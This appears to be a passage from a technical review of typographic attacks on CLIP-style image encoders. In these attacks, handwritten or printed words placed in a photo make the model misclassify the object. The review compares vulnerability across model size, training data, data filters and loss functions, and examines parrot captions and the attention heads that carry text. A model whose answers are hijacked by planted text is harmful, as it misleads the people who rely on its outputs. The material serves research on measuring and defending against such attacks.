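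The drop caused by misleading labels grows with more training. For ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp's selected data, the drop is −0.9 points after 128 million samples and 19.6 points after about 13 billion. For ViT-B/16, it is 18.1 points after about 1 billion samples and 30.8 after 13 billion. In both comparisons, the longer run also had more distinct pairs, because DataComp supplies a larger pool for longer runs. Two ViT-g/14 encoders avoid this problem because both were trained on LAION-2B. Their drop was 29.9 points after 12 billion samples and 37.1 after 34 billion, though the longer run also used larger batches.

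The results are less consistent for LAION-400M and LAION-2B, a larger collection from the same organisation. OpenCLIP's encoders saw about 13 billion samples from the first and 32 to 34 billion from the second. With the larger collection, the drop fell from 33.2 to 23.8 points for B/32, stayed near 30 for B/16 and rose from 32.3 to 36.5 for L/14. The B/32 change is in the opposite direction to the DataComp result. More training therefore makes a previously unaffected encoder vulnerable, but once an encoder can read, further training alone has no consistent effect.

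### Larger encoders trained on the same data

The table compares encoders of different sizes trained on the same data collection. MetaCLIP is Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's unpublished method of selecting data. It has a version with 400 million image-text pairs and a larger one. CLIPA is a training method that reduces compute by using shrunken images for most of the training and full-size images at the end.

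| Training data | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 | bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 33.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 | | | |
| LAION-2B | 23.8 | 29.6 | 36.5 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 28.5 |
| DataComp, 13 billion samples | 19.6 | 30.8 | 39.1 | | | |
| DataComp, CLIPA recipe | | | 26.9 | 35.0 | | 31.6 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 20.2 | 40.0 | 41.0 | | | |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 18.5 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 37.1 | | 31.3 |
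| OpenAI | 35.7 | 57.9 | 59.0 | | | |

In every row except LAION-400M, the smallest encoder has the smallest drop. The drop then rises by 8 to 23 points as encoders get larger and levels off. In all three rows that include bigG, the largest encoder, its drop is 3 to 8 points smaller than H/14's, and a straight line fits none of these rows well.

With printed notes, which are easier to read than handwritten ones, the largest LAION-2B encoder is slightly less vulnerable than the smallest. The drop rises from 42.3 points for B/32 to 50.8 for L/14 and 52.0 for g/14, then falls to 40.5 for bigG. Part of the rise with handwritten notes probably occurs because larger or finer-grained encoders can read handwriting that B/32 cannot.

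The drop changes little with size in OpenAI's ResNets. It is 61.2 points for RN50, the smallest, and 57.8, 65.3, 61.7 and 66.9 for the next four. All of them already choose the word more often than the object, which left less room for the drop to grow. The drop rises more steadily in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, trained on LAION-2B at a fixed 256 pixels. It is 30.2 points for the base size, 32.2 for the large and 34.5 for the extra-large. These increases are small, and the number of training samples also grew along this series, from 13 to 34 billion.

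The larger SigLIP encoders, by contrast, are no more vulnerable than the B/16, and at 256 pixels the L/16 is clearly less vulnerable. Google trained these encoders on WebLI, its private collection of web pictures and captions. At 256 pixels the drop is 18.4 points for B/16 and 13.1 for L/16. At 384 pixels it is 15.2 for B/16, 12.4 for L/16 and 14.2 for the 400-million-parameter version with a patch size of 14.

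### Patch size and resolution

Westerhoff and colleagues noticed that encoders with smaller patches tend to be more susceptible. Comparing B/32 with B/16 isolates the effect of patch size better than any other comparison in the table, because the parameter count barely changes. Moving to B/16 increases the accuracy drop by 5.8 points on LAION-2B, 11.2 on DataComp, almost 20 on both MetaCLIP collections and 22.2 for OpenAI. The drop shrinks only on LAION-400M, by 3.4 points.

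Going from B/16 to L/14, which mainly adds parameters, increased the drop by 7.0 points on LAION-2B, 8.4 on DataComp, 2.5 on LAION-400M, and about 1 for OpenAI and the smaller MetaCLIP collection. On the full MetaCLIP collection, it reduced the drop by 2.1 points. So in most families the largest single increase came from finer patches rather than more parameters. This fits the reading explanation, since letters that share a patch are harder to tell apart. Among encoders with a patch size of 14, adding parameters increased the drop in the CLIPA series, left it about the same from L/14 to H/14 elsewhere, and reduced it from H/14 to bigG.

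Resolution has no consistent effect on the drop. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has a drop of 59.0 points at 224 pixels and 65.4 at 336. Among the CLIPA encoders, the same increase in resolution lowered the drop by 2 points for L/14 and raised it by about 4 for H/14 and bigG. SigLIP B/16's drop fell from 17.8 points at 224 pixels to 14.0 at 512. Finer detail makes text more legible, which should increase the drop, but it also makes the object clearer, which increases its lead over the wrong label. The second effect may have been stronger in SigLIP.

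Even the OpenAI result varies with the test images. The two resolutions are almost equally accurate on printed notes, but the 336-pixel version is 6 points less accurate on PAINT and 3 points more accurate on RTA-100.

### Data filters

Seven ViT-B/16 encoders in the table show how much the choice of training pairs matters. The DataComp team trained them all with the same recipe for about 1 billion samples, but used different filters to select the pairs from CommonPool, a large and mostly raw collection of web images and captions.

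| Filter applied to CommonPool | Accuracy with the note | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Caption matches an ImageNet class | 91.8% | 6.5 |
| Image resembles ImageNet images | 91.0% | 7.5 |
| Basic rules on captions and image size | 90.1% | 8.5 |
| None | 88.7% | 9.3 |
| DataComp's best filter | 80.1% | 18.1 |
| LAION's filter | 79.2% | 18.4 |
| High similarity score from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 71.2% | 27.4 |

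All seven score between 97.6% and 98.6% on clean photographs, so differences in object recognition don't explain the 21-point spread. The bottom three filters use a CLIP model to decide which image-caption pairs match well enough to keep. DataComp's best filter combines a CLIP match score with the ImageNet image test. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that filtering with OpenAI's encoder passes its weakness to misleading labels on to the new encoder, presumably because an encoder that can read gives high scores to images whose captions repeat the text in them.

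The filters made almost no difference at 128 million samples, where the notes had no effect on any encoder. For ViT-L/14 at 13 billion samples, the drop is 24.8 points without a filter, 24.5 with LAION's, 39.1 with DataComp's and 41.9 with the similarity score. The B/16 had one of its smaller drops on unfiltered data, but at this scale the drop was large even without a filter. Each of the four L/14 drops is 6 to 21 points larger than the B/16's with the same filtering, though the L/14 encoders were also trained on more samples, had more parameters and used slightly smaller patches.

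Changing only the filter on a B/16 shifted the drop by 21 points, more than the 13-point shift from scaling B/32 to g/14 on LAION-2B.

### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP's encoders have drops of 10 to 18 points, while almost every fully trained encoder with the softmax loss has a drop above 18. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because SigLIP was also trained on different data, WebLI, and the collection contains no softmax encoder trained on WebLI. Data alone can produce drops as low as SigLIP's, as the CommonPool encoders show. Within SigLIP, the multilingual version of B/16 at 256 pixels has a drop of 9.7 points, compared with 18.4 for the standard version, though both use the same loss and patch size.

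Westerhoff and colleagues tried to hold the data fixed by comparing two CLIP and two SigLIP models that share a multilingual training set. Under attack, SigLIP averaged 75.8% accuracy and CLIP 69.0%. This 7-point gap shrinks to 4 points when the models are compared by how much accuracy they lost relative to clean images. The smaller SigLIP model lost more than the smaller CLIP model (21.0 points against 18.0), while the larger SigLIP model lost 11 points less than the larger CLIP model.

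Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, also found SigLIP moderately less vulnerable than OpenAI's CLIP. They suggested that SigLIP's training, which judges each image-text pair separately, might reinforce spurious associations less than CLIP's, which makes pairs compete. They did not test this, and in their comparison, too, the models were trained on different data.

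### The same encoders on other pictures

The LAION-2B series shows the same general pattern on the two older collections, RTA-100 and PAINT. From B/32 to bigG, accuracy on RTA-100 is 66.0%, 64.2%, 56.4%, 55.6%, 50.1% and 58.5%. On PAINT it is 68.2%, 64.5%, 59.1%, 51.8%, 54.5% and 56.4%, and the differences among the last three are within sampling error. The accuracy of the DataComp ViT-B/32 on RTA-100 falls from 92.2% to 76.3% as the number of training samples grows from 128 million to 13 billion. SigLIP's accuracy again does not fall steadily with size, although its L/16 at 384 pixels does worse on PAINT than any of the B/16 versions.

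Liu and colleagues tested the five LAION-2B encoders of size B/16 and larger on a harder task. They used an image-editing model to add a wrong class name to each of the 5,000 validation images in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The name appeared as a neon sign, billboard, engraved plate or other plausible object. Each encoder then classified the edited images, with all 100 classes as options. The paper also reports accuracy on the unedited images, so the drops in accuracy can be calculated.

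| Encoder | Clean accuracy | With the added word | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 54.6% | 20.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.0% | 58.2% | 21.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 83.8% | 56.6% | 27.2 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.8% | 57.0% | 26.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 85.3% | 62.3% | 23.0 |

The drop in accuracy again rises with encoder size, levels off and then falls at bigG, although accuracy under attack is highest for the largest encoder. That accuracy matters more when choosing an encoder to use, but the drop better shows whether the text has gained influence.

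Liu and colleagues also counted how often the encoder named the written word itself, which measures text reliance more directly than the measures above. Errors caused by text covering the object would rarely produce that answer. On RTA-100, the share rose from 30.8% for B/16 to 45.8% for g/14, then fell to 32.5% for bigG. It did not fall for bigG on the 180 sticky-note photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, which use only eight attack words. On those, bigG named the written word in 51.1% of cases, 10 points more than g/14.

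Printed words can cover part of the object, but this explains little of the pattern. *Dyslexify* reports accuracy drops of 27.4, 27.9, 29.7, 36.5 and 23.2 points for the models from B/16 to bigG on ImageNet-100 images with words printed at random places. When the words were located with text detection and blurred, accuracy was only 4 to 6 points lower than on clean images. The remaining 19 to 33 points of each drop depended on legible letters.

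Qraitem and colleagues compared ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14 and reported that larger encoders are more vulnerable to text attacks, which they attributed to better character recognition. They searched 12 million web images for text, other than class names, that pushes an encoder toward a chosen class, and found near-misspellings such as "senors" for the class "senior". To exclude errors caused by the text covering part of the image, they counted an attack as successful only if the encoder still gave the right answer when a blank mask replaced the text. The three encoders fall within the range where the SCAM drops rise in most families, but their patches also become finer from B/32 to L/14. The result therefore agrees with the regrouped table but does not separate the effect of parameters from that of image detail.

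### How pooling hides a trend within families

The six LAION-2B encoders and OpenAI's B/32, B/16 and L/14 show how the pooled plot and the family comparisons can both be right. The correlation between the accuracy drop and the logarithm of the image encoder's parameter count is about +0.47 within the LAION-2B group and +0.52 within the OpenAI group, but −0.11 for all nine encoders together.

The reason is that a pooled covariance has two parts. With $s$ for the logarithm of size, $d$ for the drop and $f$ for the family,

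$$\operatorname{cov}(s,d)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(s,d\mid f)\big]+\operatorname{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid f],\,\mathbb{E}[d\mid f]\big)$$

The first term is the average trend within families, which is positive here. The second compares the family averages. It is negative because OpenAI's encoders are smaller on average than the LAION-2B ones but have a larger mean drop, 51 points against 32. In magnitude, it is 1.5 times the first term.

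Several such differences act at once in the full set of 99. OpenAI's small and medium encoders have the largest drops and SigLIP's large encoders have small ones, which lowers the correlation between size and drop. The thirteen briefly trained B/32 encoders have no drop, which raises it. A correlation coefficient also poorly describes drops that peak at H/14 or g/14 and then fall. The lack of a pooled correlation therefore means that, among the released encoders, choosing a smaller one is not safer. It does not show that an encoder's vulnerability would stay the same if only its size changed.

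### What still differs within a family

Regrouping removes the differences between training collections but leaves others. The LAION-2B encoders were trained on between 32 and 39 billion samples, with different batch sizes, and their image detail differs between B/32, B/16 and L/14. Each encoder also comes from a single training run, so the table cannot show how much the results would vary with a different random seed. Successive checkpoints of the same LAION-400M runs differ by less than half a point, but this does not measure variation between separate runs.

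The training recipe can matter as much as size. On DataComp's data, ViT-L/14's drop is 39.1 points with standard training and 26.9 with the CLIPA recipe. On LAION-2B, the drop is 36.3 for the standard 224-pixel H/14 and 27.3 for a 336-pixel H/14 trained with CLIPA. CLIPA trains mostly on shrunken images, which leaves fewer legible words to learn from. This might explain the smaller drops, though no one has tested it directly.

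The text encoder usually grows with the image encoder, and it produces the label vectors used to compare the object with the word. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives evidence that enlarging the text encoder alone can change results. The study paired the same base-sized image encoder with text encoders of different sizes. Average zero-shot accuracy was 37.6% with the largest and 38.4% with the smallest, and the gap appeared in all three random seeds. This was the smallest loss in the experiment, which did not test misleading words. An oversized text encoder could narrow the object's lead over the wrong label without any change in how the image encoder treats writing.

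### Reading scores beside accuracy drops

The five encoders with IIIT5K scores can be matched to the LAION-2B row of the SCAM table. *Dyslexify* names its smallest model only as "ViT-B", but Liu and colleagues list its published results under ViT-B/16. It is less clear which g/14 *Dyslexify* used, because two LAION-2B versions exist. Its unaltered g/14 scores 50.0% on RTA-100, closer to the 50.1% that Westerhoff and colleagues report for the longer-trained version than to the 54.7% for the other. This suggests that *Dyslexify* used the longer-trained version but doesn't establish it, because the two papers' RTA-100 scores for B/16 differ by 8 points.

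If the g/14 is the longer-trained version, the first four encoders rank in the same order on both measures. Their medium-lexicon reading scores are 29.2% for B/16, 35.0% for H/14, 35.8% for L/14 and 37.3% for g/14, and their SCAM drops, in the same order, are 29.6, 36.3, 36.5 and 37.1 points. The three larger encoders are close enough that their order could be chance, but B/16 is clearly lower on both measures. If the g/14 is the other version, whose drop is 29.9 points, the two measures would agree much less.

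The bigG encoder breaks the pattern in either case. It has the highest reading accuracy of the five (45.1%) and the smallest drop (28.5 points). Better reading and lower text reliance can therefore go together, as in the third row of the table of imaginary encoders. In the clock example's terms, the object's lead $m$ must have grown relative to the word's shift $w$, but the published accuracies cannot show which of the two changed. The cosines between each picture and its two labels, with and without the note, would show this. Anyone could compute them without training a model, because all of these encoders are public.

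None of these comparisons include the newest encoders. Liu and colleagues (2026) still used LAION-2B encoders for their classification tests. Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2 and Meta released Perception Encoder in 2025, but a search of preprints from June 2025 to October 2026 found no misleading-label test of either one on its own. SigLIP 2 has documented gains in reading at high resolution, but it is unknown whether it also relies more on text.

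## Experiments on captions that repeat the words in the image

Released encoders differ in training data as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate why they learned to read text in images. Training new encoders on deliberately chosen data can isolate the cause. Lin and colleagues did this after counting how common captions that repeat the words in the image, which they named "parrot captions", are in LAION-2B, the training data for many encoders in the previous section.

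### How often captions repeat printed words

Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on all 1.99 billion images in LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. For each image they then computed the share of caption words that also appear in the picture,

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of distinct words in the caption and $O$ the set of words that the program read in the image. One LAION caption is "Be Mine Wall Clock", and the clock has "Be Mine" printed on it. Two of the four caption words appear in the picture, so the overlap is 0.5. The measure ignores word order and counts a repeated word once.

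The average overlap is 15.4% across the whole dataset, with pictures without text counting as zero, and 28.2% among pictures that contain text. Exact matching misses any word that the program misspells, so the team also counted near matches using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. This raised the averages to 30.5% and 55.8%. The true values probably lie between the exact-match and near-match averages, because near matching can also pair different words with similar spellings.

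Exact matching finds that the caption repeats at least one word from the picture in 664 million pairs, which is a third of the dataset and 61% of the pairs whose pictures contain text. The paper's introduction gives the second share as above 90%, but its counts support 61%. The pictures include book covers, posters, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides.

Smaller checks by hand gave fairly similar results. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs and found text related to the caption in about 40% of them. In 20.7% of the pairs, text was the only thing connecting the picture to its caption. In another 19.1%, the depicted object also matched the caption, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". A further 9.8% contained unrelated text, such as a website's name. In *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives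 for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) estimated by inspection that up to about 30% of pictures display part of their caption.

Parrot captions are rarer in CC12M, a set of web images filtered with rules instead of a CLIP model. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of its images and an average overlap of 6.2% between the caption and the words in the image.

### Painting out the words

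Captions that repeat the words in an image matter only if the encoder uses those words to match the caption to the image. To test whether OpenAI's ViT-B/32 does this, Lin and colleagues painted over the text with colours from the surrounding pixels and measured how the cosine similarity between image and caption changed. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like the text in another image.

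| Picture compared with its caption | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| No text in the picture | 0.322 |
| Text left in place | 0.336 |
| Random areas painted over | 0.326 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption painted over | 0.299 |

Painting over all the text lowered the cosine similarity between a picture and its caption by 0.038, compared with 0.010 for random areas. Painting over only the repeated words lowered it almost as much as painting over all the text, while painting over random areas matched to those words lowered it by just 0.002. The repeated words therefore add about 0.035 to the similarity. In the earlier example, the gap between "taxi" and "clock" was only 0.02.

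These averages probably overstate the effect for web pictures in general. LAION-2B's cutoff of 0.28 removed low-scoring pairs, so pairs that passed because of printed words are overrepresented. CC12M does not have this problem. Painting out all its text lowered the mean cosine across the whole dataset from 0.302 to 0.291. Since only 37% of the pictures contain text, the drop is about 0.029 per picture with text, roughly three quarters of the LAION figure. CC12M had no random-area control.

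### How one encoder's reading shapes the next one's data

LAION's makers kept image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above a cutoff. This favours parrot captions, which repeat words shown in the image, and OpenCLIP's encoders then trained on the result, creating a feedback loop. With the text painted out, LAION images that contain text score on average only 0.017 above the cutoff, so many of these pairs would probably have been rejected without the text.

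A stricter cutoff on the cosine score favours text even more. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how much this score fell when they painted the repeated words out of the image. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.380, compared with 0.326 for pairs whose score rose. They then trained a ResNet-50 on 3 million pairs from each group. The model trained on the higher-scoring pairs classified 0.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 12.5% for the other model.

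Radenovic and colleagues found a similar effect at a much larger scale. They raised LAION-2B's cutoff to 0.35, which shrank the dataset from 1.98 billion to 440 million pairs, and trained a ViT-B/32 on 4 billion samples from each version. ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.8% to 52.5%. They attribute the drop to the loss of useful pairs. The larger share of parrot captions may also have contributed.

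Filtering by CLIP score does help when the starting data is raw. On DataComp's unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs, Maini and colleagues report 17.6% ImageNet accuracy without a filter and 27.3% with a CLIP-score filter. A raw pool contains many mismatched pairs, and removing them evidently helps accuracy more than the extra text hurts it.

These experiments cover only one round of using an encoder to select training data for the next, so they do not show whether the preference for text keeps growing over repeated rounds.

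### Training runs that vary the text

In controlled runs, Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B models on subsets of equal size that differed in how many pictures contained text. To measure reading, they drew single words on blank backgrounds and computed the cosine between each image's vector and the text vector for its word. The average is the rendered-word score. The table shows results for the ResNet-50s trained on 3 million pairs.

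| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy, LAION-2B subset | ImageNet accuracy, CC12M subset | Rendered-word score, CC12M subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 20.5% | 0.186 |
| None contain text | 22.8% | 20.6% | 0.121 |
| All contain text | 7.1% | 16.1% | 0.220 |

Training on pictures with more text raised the score on rendered words and lowered accuracy on objects. The order was the same in every column for ViT-B, and the LAION-2B subsets also ranked the same way on rendered words. With 12 million LAION training pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 36.0% for a random sample, 40.9% for pictures without text and 12.9% for pictures that all contained text.

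Text in the pictures reduced object recognition far more in the LAION subset than in the CC12M one, probably because the LAION captions repeated that text. A ResNet-50 trained on LAION pictures that contained text but shared no word with their captions reached 19.3% accuracy, close to the result for the random sample. When at least 30% of the caption words appeared in the picture, accuracy was 3.1%. Unrelated text did little harm, presumably because the encoder still had to use the rest of the picture to find the right caption.

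Selecting captions that repeated more of the words in the image did not raise the rendered-word score any further. The team attributes this to those captions being shorter.

Lin and colleagues also pretrained BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, on the 3-million-pair LAION subsets. Pretraining only on pictures with text, rather than on the random sample, raised its accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 15.4% to 19.1% but lowered its accuracy on general questions from 71.1% to 68.9%.

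Their largest run tested how well an encoder works when it is trained on images without text. They removed every LAION-2B picture in which the text-recognition program had found text, kept the pairs with a high CLIP score and a high rating for visual quality, and deleted near-duplicates. An encoder trained on the remaining 107 million pairs had a rendered-word score of 0.163, about half the 0.317 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, against 63.3% for OpenAI's encoder, which was trained on nearly four times as many pairs. The paper gives no score for an encoder known to be unable to read, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.163 means that this one cannot. The recognition program also misses some text, so a few parrot captions remained in the training data.

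### Why the two tests rank OpenAI's encoder differently

Lin and colleagues concluded that OpenCLIP is more biased toward text than OpenAI's CLIP, because OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B has a rendered-word score of 0.368, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model. But Westerhoff and colleagues found OpenAI's encoders easier to mislead. Two unfiltered DataComp encoders help explain the disagreement, because both papers include encoders trained on the same pools.

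| Encoder | Rendered-word score | Accuracy drop with a handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp, 128 million pairs | 0.268 | About 0 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.317 | 35.7 |
| DataComp, 1.28 billion pairs | 0.338 | 9.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 0.368 | 23.8 |

The rendered-word score is a poor guide to the accuracy drop. OpenAI's encoder has the second-lowest score and the largest drop.

Each rendered word appears on a blank background with no competing object. In the clock example's terms, the test gives some information about the word's shift $w$ but none about the object's lead $m$, so OpenCLIP could respond more strongly to writing and still be harder to mislead.

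Raw cosine similarities are not comparable between encoders, because a zero-shot answer depends on how much the labels' similarities differ. Suppose one encoder gives the right word 0.32 and wrong words 0.15, while another gives them 0.37 and 0.25. The second scores the right word higher but separates it less from the wrong ones. The words in the test also came from LAION captions, which may have favoured the encoder trained on LAION.

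The difference between printed and handwritten text does not explain the disagreement. With printed notes, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 correctly identified the object in 26.6% of Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, compared with 48.2% for the version trained on LAION-2B. Both were about 99% accurate on clean photographs.

The two findings are therefore compatible, because the rendered-word score imperfectly measures reading ability and the sticky notes test how much an encoder relies on text. It is still unknown why OpenAI's encoders rely on text so much. OpenAI has not released its 400 million training pairs, so outsiders cannot count the parrot captions in them.

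### Filtering out pictures dominated by text

Radenovic and colleagues removed parrot captions to improve object recognition. They discarded an image-caption pair if their program recognised text with a confidence of at least 0.8 and at least five characters in a row matched the caption. Although this reduced a partly filtered version of LAION-2B from 642 million to 438 million pairs, the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 trained on 4 billion samples rose from 58.7% to 61.5%.

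Maini and colleagues objected that such a rule also discards useful pictures, like the wine bottle. Their method, T-MARS, works in three steps:

1. A program locates the text in each picture without reading it.
2. It fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. A CLIP model scores the altered picture against the original caption, and the half of the pairs with the lowest scores is dropped.

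Training then uses the original pictures. In the hand-sorted sample, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pictures in which only the text matched the caption. It kept 46 of the 96 in which both text and object matched, while the character-matching rule kept 21. A ViT-B/32 trained from a pool of 64 million LAION pairs reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet without further filtering, 23.1% with the character-matching rule and 25.8% with T-MARS.

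The team also measured how each kind of picture affected accuracy. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures, added image-caption pairs of one kind at a time, kept the number of training steps fixed and tested the resulting model on ten ImageNet classes. Pictures in which only the text matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as mislabelled pictures did. Pictures in which the object matched the caption raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they had matching text, unrelated text or no text.

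So text-only pairs waste training when the goal is to recognise objects. Both studies report ordinary accuracy, so they do not show that filtering makes an encoder harder to mislead. T-MARS also keeps many images where reading the text still helps match the image to its caption.

Another option is recaptioning, which keeps the image and replaces its caption with one written by a captioning model. Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with a 2023 DataComp entry by Nguyen and colleagues that used captions written by BLIP. T-MARS performed about as well on average and more than 2 points better on ImageNet. A search for 2026 studies found none that tested encoders trained on recaptioned data against misleading words in images.

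### Captions drawn as pixels

If exposure to written words were enough to make an encoder rely on them, a model trained on captions drawn as images should be especially vulnerable to typographic attacks. *CLIPPO* (Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby, 2022) trains such a model. A single vision transformer processes both the photographs and their captions, which are rendered in a plain font on blank images, so half of its training images contain only text.

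"Image-and-Language Understanding from Pixels Only" compares CLIPPO, which receives captions as images of text, with a standard two-network CLIP and a one-network version that receives captions as ordinary text. All three were trained on WebLI. The paper reports that CLIPPO is no more vulnerable to typographic attacks than the other two. CLIPPO has to read to match captions with images, so this is evidence that more practice at reading doesn't necessarily make a model rely more on text. However, unlike images with embedded text, CLIPPO's drawn captions contain no object that the words could override.

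The same paper offers rare evidence on model size with the patch size and training data held constant. To test visual question answering, Tschannen and colleagues drew the question at the top of the picture and fine-tuned each model to answer it, so the model had to read. From size B/16 to L/16, the score of the one-network CLIP that had never seen drawn captions rose from 61.4 to 68.5. The score of CLIPPO, which had been trained on drawn captions, rose only from 66.3 to 68.1. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity may have helped the first model learn to read from web pictures whose captions repeat their text. Some of the gain could also come from fine-tuning, because a larger model may learn to read the questions faster.

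### Reading without any captions

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained encoders of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion MetaCLIP images without captions. They used DINOv2, a method that teaches a network to produce similar outputs for different views of the same image. They also trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with captions. To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to an 8-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned the language model to answer questions about images.

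Four of the benchmarks involve text, charts or documents. The caption-free encoders' average score on these four improved steadily with parameter count, while CLIP's levelled off after about 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the score also kept improving with more training images, up to the 8 billion tested. Most of the gains on other kinds of question had stopped by 2 billion images.

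The choice of images mattered as much as scale. The table gives results for encoders with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats.

| Training | Text, charts and documents | Text in photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures with captions | 36.1 | 52.6 |
| No captions, all pictures | 26.8 | 49.2 |
| No captions, only the 50.3% of pictures that contain text | 33.2 | 51.3 |
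| No captions, only the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 52.8 |

Training on the 1.3% subset raised the score for text, charts and documents by 13.6 points. Scaling to 7 billion parameters and 8 billion unfiltered images instead raised it by 12.6 points, to 39.4. Most of the small subset's benefit was on charts and documents, which are what it contains. On text in photographs, the encoder trained without captions was never more than 3.4 points behind CLIP.

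An encoder can therefore learn to record letter shapes without captions. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP links the word "spider" to the animal, but these results do not show that this encoder does the same, because the language model could make that connection after receiving the letters. The encoders have no text encoder, so they cannot do zero-shot classification with misleading labels without further training. Fan and colleagues did not test misleading words in other ways.

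### Data and scale as causes

Lin and colleagues believe parrot captions are "the source of text spotting capacity instead of emergence", where emergence means an ability that small models lack and that appears as models grow. Their runs are good evidence that the data matters, since they changed only the pictures and kept the architecture, number of pairs and training recipe the same. But they never compared small and large encoders trained on the same data, so the runs are weak evidence against a role for scale.

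| Study | Encoders | Training data | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-50, ViT-B | 3 and 12 million pairs, plus one run on 107 million | Rendered words, zero-shot tasks |
| Maini and colleagues | ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 | Pools of 2 to 128 million pairs | Zero-shot tasks |
| Radenovic and colleagues | ViT-B/32 in the filter test | 438 million to 1.98 billion pairs, 4 billion samples | Zero-shot tasks |
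| Tschannen and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | WebLI, about 2.6 billion samples | Zero-shot tasks, drawn questions, misleading words |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 to 7 billion parameters | 2 billion pictures, up to 8 billion samples | Questions about images |

The two studies that varied size on fixed data both found signs that larger encoders read better. Fan and colleagues also trained encoders of 1 to 3 billion parameters on ImageNet, where text is much less common than in web pictures, and the encoders' question-answering scores did not improve with size. ImageNet is also far smaller and less varied, so the scarcity of text may not be the only reason. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that encoders learn to read from pictures that contain text, and that larger or longer-trained encoders learn more from them.

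There is less evidence on text reliance. Of these five studies, only the one on CLIPPO reports a test with misleading words, and it varied how captions were presented, not how often they repeat the words in pictures. The closest thing to a controlled test is still the comparison of seven CommonPool encoders, whose accuracy fell by 6.5 to 27.4 points depending on the data filter. The filters changed the subjects and quality of the pictures as well as the share of parrot captions.

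## Experiments that remove reading from the encoder

Other researchers start from a trained encoder, suppress its ability to read as far as they can, and measure the effect on typographic attacks and ordinary object recognition. If the attacks become less effective while object recognition holds up, the encoder must process written words and objects at least partly separately. The most detailed study of this kind, *Dyslexify*, covers five OpenCLIP encoders from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, so it also provides evidence about scale.

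### When a printed word reaches the CLS token

A vision transformer keeps one vector, or token, for each image patch, plus the CLS token, and updates them in each layer. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads copy information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each token separately. The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so anything it later encodes about a printed word must have come from the patches through attention heads.

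*Dyslexify* printed a wrong class name at a random place on each image of ImageNet-100 and trained two linear probes on the CLS token at every layer, one to predict the depicted object and the other to predict the printed word. In all five encoders, the word probe did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network and finished above 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing among the 100 possible words. The object probe improved gradually. Both probes gained accuracy after attention blocks and tended to lose it after MLP blocks, which suggests that the MLP blocks compress or discard some of the information that the attention heads add.

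The early failure of the word probe applies only to the CLS token. The patch tokens may hold letter shapes much sooner, so the abrupt rise marks the point where the word moves into the CLS token, and the network may recognise the word earlier. The probe scores also cannot rank the encoders by reading ability, because they exceed 99% at every encoder size. Telling apart 100 known words in three typefaces is far easier than choosing among 1,000 words cropped from photographs, where the same encoders score between 29% and 45%.

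### Finding the heads that carry the word

To find the heads responsible, the team added text to 10,000 photographs that had contained almost none. They always placed it at the bottom centre, over the lowest two rows of patches. In each head, the CLS token assigns every token a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to one, and the head copies information to the CLS token in proportion to them. The typographic attention score of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ measures how much of this weight falls on the text:

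$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{P}\mathbb{1}(t)\,A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{P}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

Here $A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the weight on patch $t$ of image $x$, $P$ is the number of patches, $D$ is the set of images, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches that contain text and 0 for the rest. The formula leaves out the weight that the CLS token gives itself. Dividing the sum by the number of images gives an average share. If text fills two full rows of a 14 by 14 grid of patches, a head that spread its weight evenly would have an average share of one seventh, or about 14%.

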